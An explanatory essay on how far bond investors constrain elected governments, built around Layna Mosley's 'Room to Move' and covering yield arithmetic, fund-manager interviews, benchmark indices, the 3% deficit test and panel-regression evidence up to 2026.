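# Which government policies financial markets constrain: the evidence for a narrow set of indicators

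## How investors can put pressure on a government

Governments that spend more than they collect in taxes borrow the difference. In rich countries they borrow most of it by selling bonds to pension funds, insurers, banks and investment funds. Many of these investors are foreign, and all of them can buy another government's bonds instead. Political economists have argued for half a century about how far such investors limit what elected governments can do. Some think investors limit nearly everything, from budgets to labour law. The political scientist Layna Mosley concluded that in rich democracies, investors watch a few economy-wide figures, chiefly inflation and the budget deficit, and mostly leave governments to spend, tax and regulate as they like.

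Even a government with a balanced budget has to keep borrowing from investors to repay old debt as it falls due. According to the OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026), central governments in the organisation's 38 mostly rich member countries borrowed a record 17 trillion dollars in 2025, and close to 80% of that went to replace old debt.

### Bonds, prices and yields

A government bond is a tradable loan to a government, which pays fixed interest, called the coupon, and repays the sum it borrowed on a set date. A holder who wants the money earlier sells the bond to another investor, at whatever price that investor will pay. The St. Louis Fed's *Why Do Bond Prices and Interest Rates Move in Opposite Directions?* (2023) explains that this price depends on the interest new bonds pay. If new bonds pay 5.5% and yours pays 5%, you have to offer a discount that makes up the difference.

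The yield on a bond is the annual return a buyer earns at its current price. The arithmetic is simplest for a perpetual bond, which pays its coupon for ever and never repays the original sum. Its yield is the yearly coupon divided by the market price, as the Corporate Finance Institute's *Perpetual bonds* explains. A perpetual bond that pays 4 a year and sells for 100 yields 4%. If worried investors sell until the price falls to 80, the coupon is still 4, so the yield rises to 5%, an increase of one percentage point, or 100 basis points. The prices of ordinary bonds move less for the same change in yield, because the holder gets 100 back at the end. A ten-year bond with the same coupon needs to fall only to about 92 to yield 5%, and a one-year bond to about 99.

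The government still pays 4 on the old bond, so the fall in price costs it nothing until it next sells bonds. Nobody will lend to it at 4% when its existing bonds yield 5%, so the new bond has to offer about 5%.

Investors demand a higher yield when they see more risk that the government will not repay (default risk), that repayment will buy less than they expected (inflation risk), or that the currency of repayment will lose value (currency risk). The extra yield they demand from one government because of its policies or risks is called a premium. Yields everywhere also move with central banks' interest rates and the world economy, so researchers often look at the spread, the gap between one government's yield and that of a benchmark such as Germany or the United States.

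### What a premium costs

Suppose a government's debt equals 100% of GDP and investors start charging it an extra half a percentage point of interest. Once the government has replaced all its old bonds with new ones, it pays an additional 0.5% of GDP in interest each year. That is a sizeable increase, given that governments across the OECD spent 3.3% of GDP on interest in 2025.

The full cost builds up slowly, though. The OECD puts the average remaining life of its members' debt at eight years, and about 76% of the stock pays a fixed rate. If our government's debt falls due evenly over sixteen years, which gives an average of eight, it refinances one sixteenth in the first year, and the premium costs it about 0.03% of GDP. After eight years the cost is 0.25%. New borrowing adds to this. The average remaining life is 4.25 years in Türkiye and 13.5 in Britain, so if the debt again falls due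 evenly, the first-year cost would be about three times as large with Türkiye's maturities as with Britain's.

In its October forecast, *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), Britain's official budget watchdog, the OBR, expects public debt to peak at around 97% of GDP. Yields on British government bonds had risen since its March forecast, and the table below shows the extra interest the OBR expects as a result, along with the effects of a higher central bank rate and higher inflation.

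| Extra debt interest since March forecast, £ billion | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 | 2030-31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher bond yields | 0.4 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Higher Bank of England rate | 3.5 | 8.9 | 7.7 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Higher inflation | 12.3 | 6.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The top row shows the refinancing effect, which is close to zero at first. The rise in yields coincided with a jump in energy prices, so it does not cleanly measure the extra yield investors demand because of British policy, but refinancing works the same way whatever moves yields. Inflation, by contrast, affects the budget immediately, even if no investor sells anything, because Britain has sold many bonds whose payments rise with prices.

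A short spell of high yields therefore costs a government little, but finance ministries plan against forecasts. The British government aims to cover day-to-day spending from revenue in 2029-30, and the OBR expects it to do so with £15 billion to spare. The £5 billion that higher bond yields add to its costs in that year already counts against the margin, three years before the government pays it. The OECD reports that many governments have responded to high long-term yields by selling shorter-term bonds, which is cheaper at first but means that any later premium reaches the budget sooner.

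### Dependence on private investment

Investors can put pressure on a government through the interest it pays on its debt, but an older theory, structural dependence, describes a broader pressure. It holds that governments need private investment and therefore heed investors even when none of them lobbies. Fred Block set out the argument in a 1977 essay, reprinted in *Revising state theory* (1987). Officials of any ideology need a reasonably healthy economy, because tax revenue, the capacity to borrow and public support all shrink in a slump. Since private investors largely decide how healthy the economy is, they hold a veto over policy, even if each of them thinks only about profit. Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) reached a similar conclusion without relying on Marxism. As The New York Review of Books summarised it in 1978, businesses can threaten to perform poorly if they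 do not get what they want, and governments mostly have to accommodate them. Lindblom did think governments could bargain, because they control policy and have a legitimacy that business lacks. Przeworski and Wallerstein's *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988) tested the theory in a formal model and found it only partly right. With the right taxes and transfers in place, almost any division of consumption between wage earners and owners is compatible with continued private investment, because a tax can fall on the profits owners consume and spare those they reinvest. But a redistributive policy that would not harm investment once in force can still reduce it while owners are expecting the policy.

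That last result also applies fairly well to bonds. The price of a ten-year bond depends on what buyers expect over the next ten years, so investors can push it down in response to an election manifesto.

If every government depends on investors, business should win nearly all its political fights, but it often loses. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper, 2015) notes that earlier comparative research struggled to reconcile these losses with the supposed dependence. Culpepper prefers to treat the relation as mutual dependence, in which some companies have leverage over a state and some states can play companies off against each other. On this view, the useful question is what makes the leverage larger or smaller.

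### Capital mobility and the threat of exit

One possible source of investors' influence is capital mobility, the ease with which they can move money between countries. According to the political science site Good Authority, a business that can relocate easily has more political influence than one that can't. The site cites research by Culpepper and Raphael Reinke, who used this difference to explain why the American bank bailout was less generous than the British one.

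A bondholder can sell in minutes, while a steelmaker needs years to move a mill. Governments used to slow such sales with exchange controls, which are legal limits on taking money abroad, but Britain abolished its controls in 1979, and France and Italy had removed the last of theirs by 1990. The government has already spent the money it borrowed, and a sale only passes the claim to someone else, so selling puts pressure on the government through prices. The bond's price falls, its yield rises, and if the sellers move into another currency, the exchange rate falls too.

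Drawing on several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende, Block described how investors' reactions could bring down a left-of-centre government without anyone conspiring. The government wins an election and plans major reforms. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. The government can reassure them by promising orthodox policies. If it presses on instead, inflation worsens the trade balance, domestic and foreign money leaves, and foreigners become reluctant to lend. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and currency dealing. Firms that can no longer set their prices or move their assets stop investing, unemployment rises, shops run short of goods, and the government loses office through parliament or a coup.

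Block's story is a composite of failures, so it cannot serve as a test. It leaves out left-wing governments, such as Sweden's, that stayed in office for decades while firms went on investing. The speculators in the story react first to expected inflation, a single economy-wide figure. Block thought redistribution itself produced the inflation, because firms raise prices to protect their profits when income shifts towards workers. If that is right, investors who watch only inflation will still end up penalising redistribution. If a government can redistribute without much inflation, it is not clear what would set off the speculators' reaction.

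### The dispute of the 1990s

After governments lifted capital controls, a group of writers predicted that welfare states would shrink and converge on a common, cheaper model. In *Business and Banking* (1993), Paulette Kurzer argued that mobile firms and mobile finance were undoing the bargains with unions on which social democracy had rested in Austria, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. Philip Cerny described a "competition state" that sets policy to attract investment, whereas the welfare state had sheltered citizens from markets. Susan Strange argued in *The Retreat of the State* (1996) that authority over economies had passed from governments to markets and large firms. These writers reasoned that generous benefits need high taxes or heavy borrowing, that investors dislike both, and that investors could now take their money elsewhere. Governments that kept generous benefits would therefore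 pay more for capital until they cut them.

Divergence theorists expected national policy differences to last. Open markets expose voters to more risk, and voters may respond by demanding more social insurance. Unions, electoral systems and established programmes shape how a government reacts to outside pressure. Taxes may also help provide things investors value, such as educated workers and social peace. Geoffrey Garrett found that left-wing governments allied with strong unions continued to spend more than others as markets opened.

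The two camps partly failed to address each other's arguments, because both looked mainly at outcomes. A large welfare state might survive open markets because investors don't care about it, because they care but charge very little extra interest, or because they charge a lot and the government pays.

### How strong, and how broad

The constraint can vary in strength, which is the size of the premium investors charge for a policy they dislike, and in breadth, which is how many kinds of policy affect that premium. For example, a government might be considering two plans. One lets the deficit rise by 2% of GDP. The other raises pensions and funds the increase entirely with higher taxes, leaving the deficit unchanged. The premiums below are invented to show how the four combinations of strength and breadth differ.

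| Constraint | Premium for the larger deficit | Premium for the tax-funded pensions |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and broad | 1 percentage point | 1 percentage point |
| Strong and narrow | 1 percentage point | none |
| Weak and broad | 0.05 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Weak and narrow | 0.05 percentage points | none |

The convergence writers' prediction holds only if governments face something like the top row, where the pension plan is as expensive to finance as the deficit. In the second row, which is roughly where Mosley places rich democracies, a government can have as large a welfare state as its voters will pay taxes for, but it takes a serious risk when it borrows. In the third row, investors object to almost everything, but their objections have little effect. With debt at 100% of GDP, each plan eventually costs an extra 0.05% of GDP a year, which most governments would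 readily pay. In the last row, a government has little to fear from investors on either count.

Evidence of how strongly investors can press a government is easily confused with evidence of how many of its policies they respond to. A bond sell-off after a reckless budget shows that the pressure can be strong, but not whether the same investors would have objected to a new labour law.

### Price first, response second

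It also helps to split the process into two steps. First, investors set a price: they look at whatever they look at and demand a premium, possibly of zero. Second, the government either changes the policy or keeps it and pays. The bill in any year is roughly

extra interest (% of GDP) = premium × debt (% of GDP) × share of debt refinanced since the premium appeared.

For a government with debt of 40% of GDP, the half-point premium from the earlier example eventually costs 0.2% of GDP, compared with 0.5% for the government with debt of 100%. Two governments facing the same investors and premium can therefore reasonably make different choices. Their choices also depend on how much their voters want the policy and whether ministers expect the premium to rise.

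Strength and breadth, as defined here, describe the first step, investors' reaction to policy, and bond yields are the natural place to measure them. The record of what governments actually did is evidence about the second step, their response to investors. The second step can hide the first, because ministers who expect a penalty may drop a plan before investors price it in, and then no premium appears in the data. If a researcher finds that wealth taxes have no effect on yields, investors may be tolerant of them, or governments may have proposed only mild ones for fear of a penalty. Yields alone can't distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to ask investors.

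## What fund managers said they watch, and why

Kurzer and other writers of the 1990s thought that financial markets disliked left-wing governments. Layna Mosley read them as a doctoral student at Duke University and wondered whether anyone had evidence that investors held this view. She spent the first half of 1997 in Europe, mainly in London and Frankfurt, questioning professional investors such as fund managers, who decide which bonds pension funds, insurers and other clients hold. Her article *Room to Move* (2000) reported their answers alongside a statistical study of interest rates. She also explained why investors would watch only a few economy-wide figures, and her explanation suggests where that pattern should not hold.

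### The cost of knowing more

Mosley started from the effort it takes to gather information. A manager who buys bonds from 20 countries and follows five indicators in each has 100 figures to collect, compare and keep up to date. A sixth indicator adds another 20, so it is worth following only if it improves the manager's decisions enough to justify the extra work.

That quickly stops being true, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fund of $1 billion divides its money equally among the 20 countries, with $50 million in each. If closely studying one country's labour law raised the fund's return on that country's bonds by 0.1 percentage points, the fund would gain $50,000 a year, which probably wouldn't pay for the analyst. A fund of the same size split equally between two countries would gain $500,000. Investors who spread their money widely therefore have less reason to study any one government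 in detail. Capital mobility makes it easier for investors to leave, as the convergence writers stressed, but it also lets them spread their money, which gives them a reason to ignore most of what a government does.

Fund managers choose which indicators to watch based on which risks they think are real. Mosley argued that investors treat default by a rich democracy as practically impossible, which leaves inflation risk and currency risk, and a manager can judge those two from a short list of indicators. The list includes current inflation and the government deficit. The deficit matters because the government must find buyers for the extra bonds, and because a government that owes a lot may later be tempted to let inflation shrink the real value of its debt. Investors take the risk of default seriously for poorer borrowers, and Mosley found that they watch a much longer list of indicators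 for those countries.

Once a manager knows the deficit, knowing what the money is spent on adds little. A government that borrows £1 billion to pay nurses has to sell as many bonds as one that borrows £1 billion to build a railway. Beck-Friis (2026), of the bond fund company PIMCO, made the same point in *What Bond Markets Want From Andy Burnham*. Burnham was then the favourite to become Britain's next prime minister, and Beck-Friis warned that borrowing more to invest would be risky, because "one pound of investment still requires one pound of gilt issuance" (gilts are British government bonds). A railway might raise growth and so help to pay for itself, but Beck-Friis argued that this link is uncertain and that investors give it little weight until it shows up in the data.

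Investors still largely assume that rich countries won't default, though somewhat less firmly than before. *Capital market assumptions* (2025), by the fund manager Ninety One, calls default by rich countries that borrow in their own currencies remote, "although not impossible under certain political scenarios", and describes inflation and currency debasement as very real risks. The own-currency condition matters because euro members now borrow in a currency that none of them can create alone, and in 2012 one of them, Greece, imposed heavy losses on its private bondholders. Mosley's interviews took place before the euro existed, but her reasoning implies that investors should look at more indicators in a euro member under strain than they did in the same country in 1997.

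### Why managers use the same figures

Mosley argued that managers converge on the same figures because clients judge them against one another. If each manager had a different short list, one might sell because of inflation while another bought because of low unemployment, so the price would hardly move and the pressure on governments would be weak.

Suppose Sweden's deficit rises and one manager believes the rise is harmless because it pays for a temporary training scheme. If rival managers sell, Swedish bonds fall, and a manager who kept them reports worse results than the rivals do. That manager may be right in the end but could lose the client first. A manager who sells with the others and turns out to be wrong has at least done no worse than they have. So it makes sense for managers to watch whatever the others watch, even if they doubt that it means much. When a figure they all watch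 disappoints, many sell at once and the yield jumps. Other policies don't trigger this kind of selling. Mosley uses this incentive to explain both why the constraint is strong and why it is narrow.

Fund managers can easily watch the same indicators because they can all get the same economy-wide data from the same places. Insight Investment, another fund company, begins its check of a government's fiscal health with the budget balance. It draws on publications including the International Monetary Fund's twice-yearly *World Economic Outlook* and its *Fiscal Monitor*. Labour law is harder to compare because no equally convenient source ranks governments on its quality every six months.

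Comparison with rivals can also make managers less responsive to government policy, and later research suggests that it often does. Many clients judge managers against a benchmark index, a published list of bonds with a weight for each country. A manager who wants to stay close to the index has to hold a country's bonds whatever its government does. Cormier and Naqvi's *Delegating Discipline* studies the main index of dollar bonds from poorer countries, run by the bank JP Morgan. To enter it, a country needs an income per head and a credit rating below certain ceilings, and bonds worth at least $500 million. Its deficit and inflation are not among the criteria. Funds with at least $306 billion formally tracked this index in 2018. According to a World Bank estimate, the index explains 70% of mutual fund investment in these bonds, and over 50% even for managers who pick their own bonds.

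Cormier and Naqvi used data on developing countries from 1990 to 2015. Debt, deficits and the politics of the governing party affected how much bond money countries attracted if they were outside the index or had very low weights in it, as the usual theory predicts. These features made no systematic difference for countries well represented in the index. The study measured how much money governments could raise, so a country in the index might keep its access and still pay a higher yield. But the result complicates Mosley's argument that comparison with peers makes managers react strongly. Managers sell when the deficit rises if they fear falling behind rivals who watch it, but they keep the bonds if their fear is of straying from an index.

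Bonizzi and Kaltenbrunner (2024), in *International financial subordination in the age of asset manager capitalism*, combined interviews with data on fund managers' investments in emerging markets. They found that managers could still sell, but that their exits increasingly depended on global conditions and the composition of benchmark indices. A government can therefore lose investors without changing any policy.

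Index investors may still restrain government borrowing, even if they never look at a deficit. Moretti and colleagues (2025) estimated how government bond prices respond to the periodic rebalancing of a major emerging-market index, which forces funds to shift their holdings. They concluded that investors will hold more of a government's bonds only at a lower price, and their model suggests that this curbs later borrowing. This constraint would be even narrower than the one Mosley described, because it depends only on how many bonds the government sells.

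All of this evidence comes from poorer countries. The closest evidence from rich ones is about company bonds. *Sparse Portfolios and Benchmarking in Corporate Bond Markets* found that index weights strongly influence which of these bonds active and passive funds choose in Canada and the United States. Index weights seem likely to influence funds' choice of rich democracies' government bonds in a similar way. If so, funds would react less strongly to the shared list of figures than they did in 1997.

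### Short horizons

Managers' short time horizons narrow the list further. Mosley found that they think one to three years ahead, while many policies take much longer to affect the economy. A reform of schools or job training might raise growth in ten years, but a manager whose clients will review the results in two years gains nothing from estimating the effect.

A patient investor who expects the school reform to make the debt safer in year eight could buy ten-year bonds today and wait. But an investor who has to show results in two years profits only if other managers come to the same view by then, and they have short horizons too. The argument about horizons therefore depends on the argument about rivals, and a few patient investors with enough money would weaken both.

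In 2026, Beck-Friis described a similar disregard for the distant future but gave a different reason. Beck-Friis wrote that investors focus on this year's and next year's deficits and place little weight on plans for three or four years ahead, because outcomes rarely match plans. Even an investor with a twenty-year horizon could share that distrust. Governments can reduce it by keeping to their plans, but they have little control over how often clients review a fund manager's results.

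Some investors take a longer view, and they seem to care about more policies, as Mosley's reasoning would predict. In *Investor Stewardship of Sovereign Debt Portfolios*, Linsley-Parrish, Liu and Caldecott (2025) studied investors who try to influence governments' environmental policy. Many are "universal owners", institutions whose investments are so large and spread so widely across the economy that they cannot escape the damage from climate change by selling one country's bonds. The researchers collected 46 documents, found 23 cases in them of investors dealing directly with governments, and held 20 interviews between July 2023 and July 2024. They concluded that investors now routinely raise environmental policy with governments. In an earlier World Bank survey, over 90% of government debt managers reported getting more questions from investors about environmental, social and governance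 issues.

This widens the list of things some bondholders ask about, but it is weaker evidence that they demand higher interest rates because of them. Bondholders have no votes, and as Linsley-Parrish and colleagues point out, they have the most leverage when a government refinances and they can threaten not to buy its bonds. A fund can write to a finance ministry about deforestation and still buy the government's bonds at the market price. The researchers also chose their interviewees to learn about this practice, so the interviews can't show how common it is among bond investors generally.

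### The interviews

Mosley carried out 64 interviews in London and Frankfurt, most between January and June 1997 and the rest in the autumn of 1998. About 40% of the people she approached agreed to talk. The table in *Room to Move* covers 38 of the interviews. For each indicator, it shows what share of the managers who raised the subject called it important.

Those percentages exclude managers who never mentioned the subject. The table below converts them to shares of all 38 managers. The counts are the whole numbers that produce the published percentages. In the last row, the count could be 1 of 18 or 2 of 36, since both produce the same percentage.

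| Indicator | Called it important, of those who raised it | Published share | Share of all 38 | Share of all 38 if every silent manager also thought it important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget deficit | 28 of 29 | 96.6% | 74% | 97% |
| Inflation | 25 of 27 | 92.6% | 66% | 95% |
| How governments spend | 9 of 29 | 31% | 24% | 47% |
| Labour policy | 2 of 21 | 9.5% | 5% | 50% |
| Who governs | 1 of 18 | 5.6% | 3% | 55% |

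By this count, about three quarters of the managers called the deficit important, whereas the published figure suggests nearly all of them did. For inflation, the share falls to two thirds. Still, about three times as many managers cited the deficit as cited the way governments spend, and only two called labour policy important.

It is hard to know why a manager didn't mention a subject, but the most likely reason is indifference. A manager who thought the governing party was crucial would probably have brought it up in a conversation about how investors judge governments. The fourth column is therefore probably the best guide. The last column shows the figures if every manager who didn't mention a subject thought it important. Even then, the highest possible figure for who governs (55%) is below the lowest possible figure for inflation (66%), so gaps in the conversations can't have produced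 the ranking.

The table gives less support to the idea that investors ignore the composition of spending altogether. Nine of the 38 managers said they consider it, and their views could affect prices if they managed large funds or if others copied them. Mosley's conclusion holds for the typical manager, but the interviews alone can't show whether a quarter of the market is enough to make a government pay more to borrow when it spends in ways those investors dislike.

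### How 3% became a test

Many of the managers Mosley interviewed considered a deficit too large if it exceeded 3% of GDP. The number came from the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set conditions for joining the future euro. These included an annual deficit of no more than 3% of GDP and public debt of no more than 60%, or at least falling towards that level. The managers also applied the 3% limit to countries outside the EU, although they told Mosley they saw no good reason for that particular number.

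Some arithmetic links the treaty's two numbers. Debt stays constant as a share of GDP when

deficit (% of GDP) = debt (% of GDP) × growth ÷ (1 + growth),

where growth is the annual growth of GDP in cash terms, including inflation. With debt of 60% and growth of 5%, the deficit that keeps debt stable is about 2.9%. With debt of 120% and the same growth it is 5.7%, and with debt of 30% it is 1.4%. So 3% makes sense for some countries and is too strict or too lax for others, if the aim is to keep debt where it is.

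A manager worried about falling behind rivals needs a test that everybody knows and can check on the day the figures come out. If other managers sell when a deficit passes 3% of GDP, their selling pushes down the bond's price, whatever the deficit implies about the government's finances. Investors could have settled on 2.5% or 4%, but 3% was already well known from the Maastricht Treaty.

Governments had therefore helped to set the test by which investors judged them, and they learned to pass it. In early 1998, the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin* (1998) said that most EU countries had probably run deficits of 3% of GDP or less in 1997, the year that counted for joining the euro. Some of this reflected real restraint, but some came from temporary measures. Italy, for example, levied a one-off "tax for Europe" and later refunded much of it. A test based only on the total preserves a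 government's autonomy to choose how to meet it, but also rewards measures that improve the figure for a single year.

The 3% figure was still in use in 2026, when Beck-Friis suggested that Britain, which has left the EU, should bring its deficit down to about 3% of GDP from the 4 to 5% it had borrowed over the past year. Unlike the managers of 1997, Beck-Friis had a reason for the figure, which was that debt should begin to stabilise at that point. The formula gives roughly the same result. In the Bank of England's *Market Participants Survey results* (2026), the median respondent put long-run growth at 1.33% a year and inflation in five years' time at 2%, which makes cash growth about 3.3% if prices across the whole economy rise at the same rate. With debt at the OBR's expected peak of about 97% of GDP, a deficit of about 3.1% holds it steady. This is close to the treaty's 3% because Britain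 now has more debt and slower growth than the treaty's figures were based on, and the two differences nearly cancel out.

Britain's experience suggests that a government will find it difficult to get investors to adopt an easier test. A chapter published by the IFS, a British research institute, warned that changing the government's own fiscal rules would probably look self-serving. Beck-Friis added that redefining the debt target, as the finance minister Rachel Reeves did in 2024, rarely persuades investors, because they compare countries' debt on a like-for-like basis, often using the gross figure. The Maastricht limit probably caught on partly because it was the same for everyone and no single government could rewrite it. Investors have little reason to replace the tests they already use with a rule that a country invents for itself and changes when it becomes hard to meet.

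But governments can add to what investors watch. According to Linsley-Parrish and colleagues, Chile, Uruguay and Slovenia have sold sustainability-linked bonds, most of which pay a higher interest rate if the issuer misses an environmental target. Fund managers would ordinarily have no reason to follow such a target, but they have to once it determines what the bond pays.

### Whom Mosley asked, and when

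Mosley has been frank about the limits of her interviews. In her 2019 reflections on *Room to Move*, she recalled that she "didn't really have much idea" how to do this kind of research, and that her advisers suggested she "talk to people" and work it out from there. She found investors through professional directories, word of mouth and financial journalists, and wrote to them by post. She took notes but did not record the interviews, partly because she worried that recording would change the tone of the conversation. Linsley-Parrish and colleagues, by contrast, recorded 17 of their 20 interviews.

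The table turns conversations into percentages, so someone had to decide whether, for example, a remark about pensions counted as calling the composition of spending important. Without recordings, nobody can check those decisions. With 28 managers on one side and two on the other, a few doubtful cases would not change the result for the deficit and labour policy. They could matter for spending composition, where reclassifying four managers in the same direction would change the share of all 38 from 24% to either 13% or 34%.

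People who answered the letters may also differ from those who didn't, which could bias the answers in either direction. An investor willing to give a political scientist an hour may be more interested in politics than most, so the table might overstate how much investors care about it. Alternatively, investors who sold bonds because they disliked socialists may have preferred not to tell a researcher. Mosley wrote that she would now report more about whom she recruited and who refused, and perhaps about political and economic conditions at the time of each interview. The sample also leaves out investors based in New York, because the fieldwork grant covered only western Europe.

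The timing of the interviews may be a more serious problem. Britain held an election on 1 May 1997, in the middle of the main round. Labour was clearly about to win, and it had promised to keep to the Conservatives' spending limits for two years and not to raise income tax rates. A London fund manager who said that spring that it didn't matter who governed may only have meant that the two parties' plans were similar. That answer is weak evidence of how the same manager would have seen a party that planned to nationalise industries or borrow much more. Governments with such plans were rare in rich democracies in the 1990s, possibly because politicians expected investors to punish them.

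European managers also had a special reason to watch deficits in 1997. A country that met the treaty's conditions would join the euro, and its currency could then no longer fall against the German mark. Buyers of Italian bonds stood to gain a great deal if Italy qualified and to lose if it didn't, and the deficit was one of the main factors in that decision. Investors may care about deficits in normal times too, but 28 managers out of 29 could be an unusually high count.

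Mosley thought the follow-up interviews were well timed, because they came just after the Asian financial crisis and let her ask more about how investors judge poorer borrowers. The crisis may also have made managers less worried about rich countries. The Bank of England reported that as the crisis deepened in late 1997, the major government bond markets rallied because investors favoured their higher credit ratings. Managers who had just seen investors buy rich countries' bonds for safety were unlikely to spend much time on the details of those countries' policies.

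Mosley said that the interviews and the statistical analysis gave fairly consistent results, and thought this probably helped reviewers trust the interviews. The consistency eases the worry that she talked to unusual people, since yields also reflect the trades of investors who never answered her letter. It helps less with the worry about timing, because both kinds of evidence leave out untried parties and policies.

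### What investors say in 2025 and 2026

The Bank of England's regular survey of market participants is the nearest thing to a current official survey of British bond investors. In July 2026, 78 participants answered. The Bank asked them to weight the factors behind their near-term expectations for its interest rate. On average they gave 27.3% to energy and commodity prices, 19.6% to economic activity and jobs, 18.7% to inflation excluding energy, 17.2% to forward-looking signs of inflation, 15.3% to the Bank's communications and 1.8% to everything else.

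The Bank wrote this list, so its narrowness may not show that managers watch only a few things. The Bank did not offer the budget, labour law or the governing party as answers, and people asked about the central bank's rate are likely to mention inflation anyway. The survey closed on 17 July, three days before Burnham became prime minister, and contained no question about the change of prime minister. The participants also forecast the yield on ten-year British government bonds, and the middle half expected between 4.7% and 5% at the end of the year. They might agree this closely because they use the same data and watch one another, or because each independently starts from the current market yield.

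Fund companies' commentary addresses Mosley's questions more directly. Beck-Friis wrote that "the precise mix – and even the overall level – of taxes and spending" matters less to the bond market than how much the government has to borrow now and in the near term. Most of Mosley's managers told her much the same nearly thirty years earlier, though Beck-Friis was not answering a researcher's questions. The comment is one person's view of a market in which PIMCO trades, and it was published as advice to an incoming government.

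One fund company in the same market appears to contradict the claim that investors don't mind how a government spends. Aberdeen Investments' *Gilt yields read all about it*, written in the run-up to the 2025 budget, argued that complying with the government's fiscal rules was not enough. It said tax rises were coming and additional spending cuts might help, but "what markets really want to see is action on mounting welfare spending". It noted that the government had abandoned an attempt to reform benefits that summer.

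Another reading, suggested by the word "mounting", is that Aberdeen singled out welfare because it is growing, and a growing programme means larger deficits later. A government could remove that objection by paying for the growth with an equally reliable tax, though this wouldn't satisfy investors who dislike welfare spending as such. Aberdeen's commentary doesn't make clear which objection it had in mind. Aberdeen also complained that the government's decision to raise National Insurance, a tax on earnings and payrolls, risked higher inflation, so it objected to a particular tax because of its possible effect on one of the headline figures.

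In both cases, investors care about a specific policy because it gives them information about a number on the short list. The boundary of the narrow constraint is therefore less clear than the table of 38 managers suggests. A minister who believes that investors ignore welfare policy might find that they have started to treat one benefit as a sign of where the deficit is heading. The government would then face pressure over that benefit, although a convincing way to pay for it would remove the pressure.

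### Whether the answers match the trades

Managers can trade on something other than what they say they watch without lying. Mosley recalled that nearly all her interviewees were men, and that being a young woman probably helped at times because senior men were eager to explain how things worked. A person explaining a job to a student tends to describe how it is supposed to work. The textbook method for judging a government bond starts with inflation and deficits, so a manager who mostly follows hunches about politicians might well describe that method instead.

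Markets also react to events that no fund manager listed as an indicator. In the summer of 2025, Reeves was visibly upset in parliament, and long-term borrowing costs jumped by about 0.20 percentage points in one afternoon, although no inflation or deficit figure had changed. Beck-Friis attributed the jump to speculation that Britain might get a new finance minister and a different fiscal strategy. If so, investors cared who was in office because of how much they thought a successor would borrow. A manager who trades on this could truthfully tell an interviewer that only the deficit matters, even though the government would experience the trading as pressure over whom to appoint.

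A single episode is also hard to interpret. Watts (2026), in *Bond Watch*, describes Burnham's arrival and his remark that Britain should not be "in hock" to the bond market, after which yields rose. Britain's ten-year yield rose from about 4.6% in the first half of June to above 5% at the end of July. But yields in the United States and Europe followed much the same path, and Watts attributed most of the rise to wider events. Someone who looked only at British yields could easily have mistaken the rise for a large penalty for a politician's attitude.

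Even if every manager described their habits accurately, interviews would show how many of them pay attention to a policy, but not how much it affects the yield the government pays. That yield results from all of their trades together, so it can reflect information that most bondholders never look at. Suppose 35 managers ignore labour law and three specialists study it closely. If the specialists think a new law will raise inflation, they sell for as long as the price seems too high to them. With enough money behind them, they could move the yield by themselves, and the other 35 would see the change without knowing its cause. With less money, or with clients who lose patience, they would give up before the price reflected the new law.

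## What bond yields respond to: inflation, deficits and the make-up of spending

Interviews can't show which policies actually raise a government's borrowing costs, so researchers also compare bond yields with the policies governments adopted. Mosley did this in the statistical half of *Room to Move*, and economists have since repeated the comparison with more countries and better ways of separating cause from effect.

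### How a panel regression works

Mosley used monthly data on 15 rich democracies from 1981 to 1995. The data can be laid out as a table with one row for each country in each month, up to 2,700 rows, and columns for the government's bond yield, inflation, the deficit and other figures. A regression finds the weights, called coefficients, that best predict the yield from the other columns. It is called a panel regression because the rows follow several countries over time.

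Estimating all the coefficients at once helps to separate influences that often occur together. Suppose one country has inflation of 8%, a deficit of 9% of GDP and a yield of 12%, while another has 3%, 2% and 7%. These two rows can't show how much of the gap in yields comes from inflation and how much from the deficit. With enough rows that combine high inflation with a small deficit, or the reverse, the model can estimate the two coefficients separately. The coefficient on the deficit is the difference in yield between rows that differ by 1% of GDP in their deficits but match on everything else in the model. It measures an association, and larger deficits could be either a cause or a result of higher yields.

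Mosley finds that bond yields are 0.23 percentage points higher when inflation is one point higher, but only 0.05 points higher when the deficit is larger by 1% of GDP. They are 0.40 points higher when American yields are one point higher.

A government that moved from a deficit of 10% of GDP to a balanced budget would therefore have lowered its yield by about half a percentage point. With debt of 60% of GDP, that would eventually save it 0.3% of GDP a year, and few governments would attempt this for the saving alone. A one-point rise in American yields, which the government could not control, would have cancelled most of the gain.

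Mosley's estimate, that yields rise by 0.05 points for each 1% of GDP in the deficit, is a far weaker effect than the interviews imply, since nearly every manager who discussed the deficit called it important. Part of the mismatch may come from fitting a straight line to a threshold. Suppose investors charge an extra 0.4 points once a deficit passes 3% of GDP and otherwise ignore its size. If deficits are spread evenly between zero and 10%, the best-fitting straight line rises by the same 0.05 points for each 1% of GDP. A government just under the threshold would then face a larger increase in yields from a small rise in its deficit than the estimate suggests, though an increase of 0.4 points would still not be a crisis.

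### Why the effect of deficits can look too small

Recessions are a bigger problem for estimating how deficits affect yields. In a slump, tax revenue falls and the deficit grows, while the central bank cuts interest rates, which pulls yields down. Large deficits then coincide with low yields even if investors demand higher yields when deficits grow. Davis and Derr (2026), in *The Interest Rate Effect of Government Debt and Deficits*, explain that this pushes estimates of the effect downwards, and that older studies comparing current deficits with current interest rates reached no consistent answer.

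The usual remedy is to replace the actual deficit with a forecast for several years ahead, when the recession should be over. *Government borrowing cost and budget deficits* (Peppel-Srebrny 2017, revised 2020) compares the two measures. The actual figures cover 31 rich economies between 1990 and 2014, and the deficits exclude interest payments, so a rise in yields cannot enlarge them automatically. An actual deficit larger by 1% of GDP is associated with a yield 0.03 percentage points higher. With governments' own forecasts for three or four years ahead, the figure is 0.13 points. The forecasts cover only EU countries from 1998, less than a third of the observations, so the difference may partly reflect the smaller sample. But a larger figure is what we would expect if recessions hide part of the link between deficits and yields.

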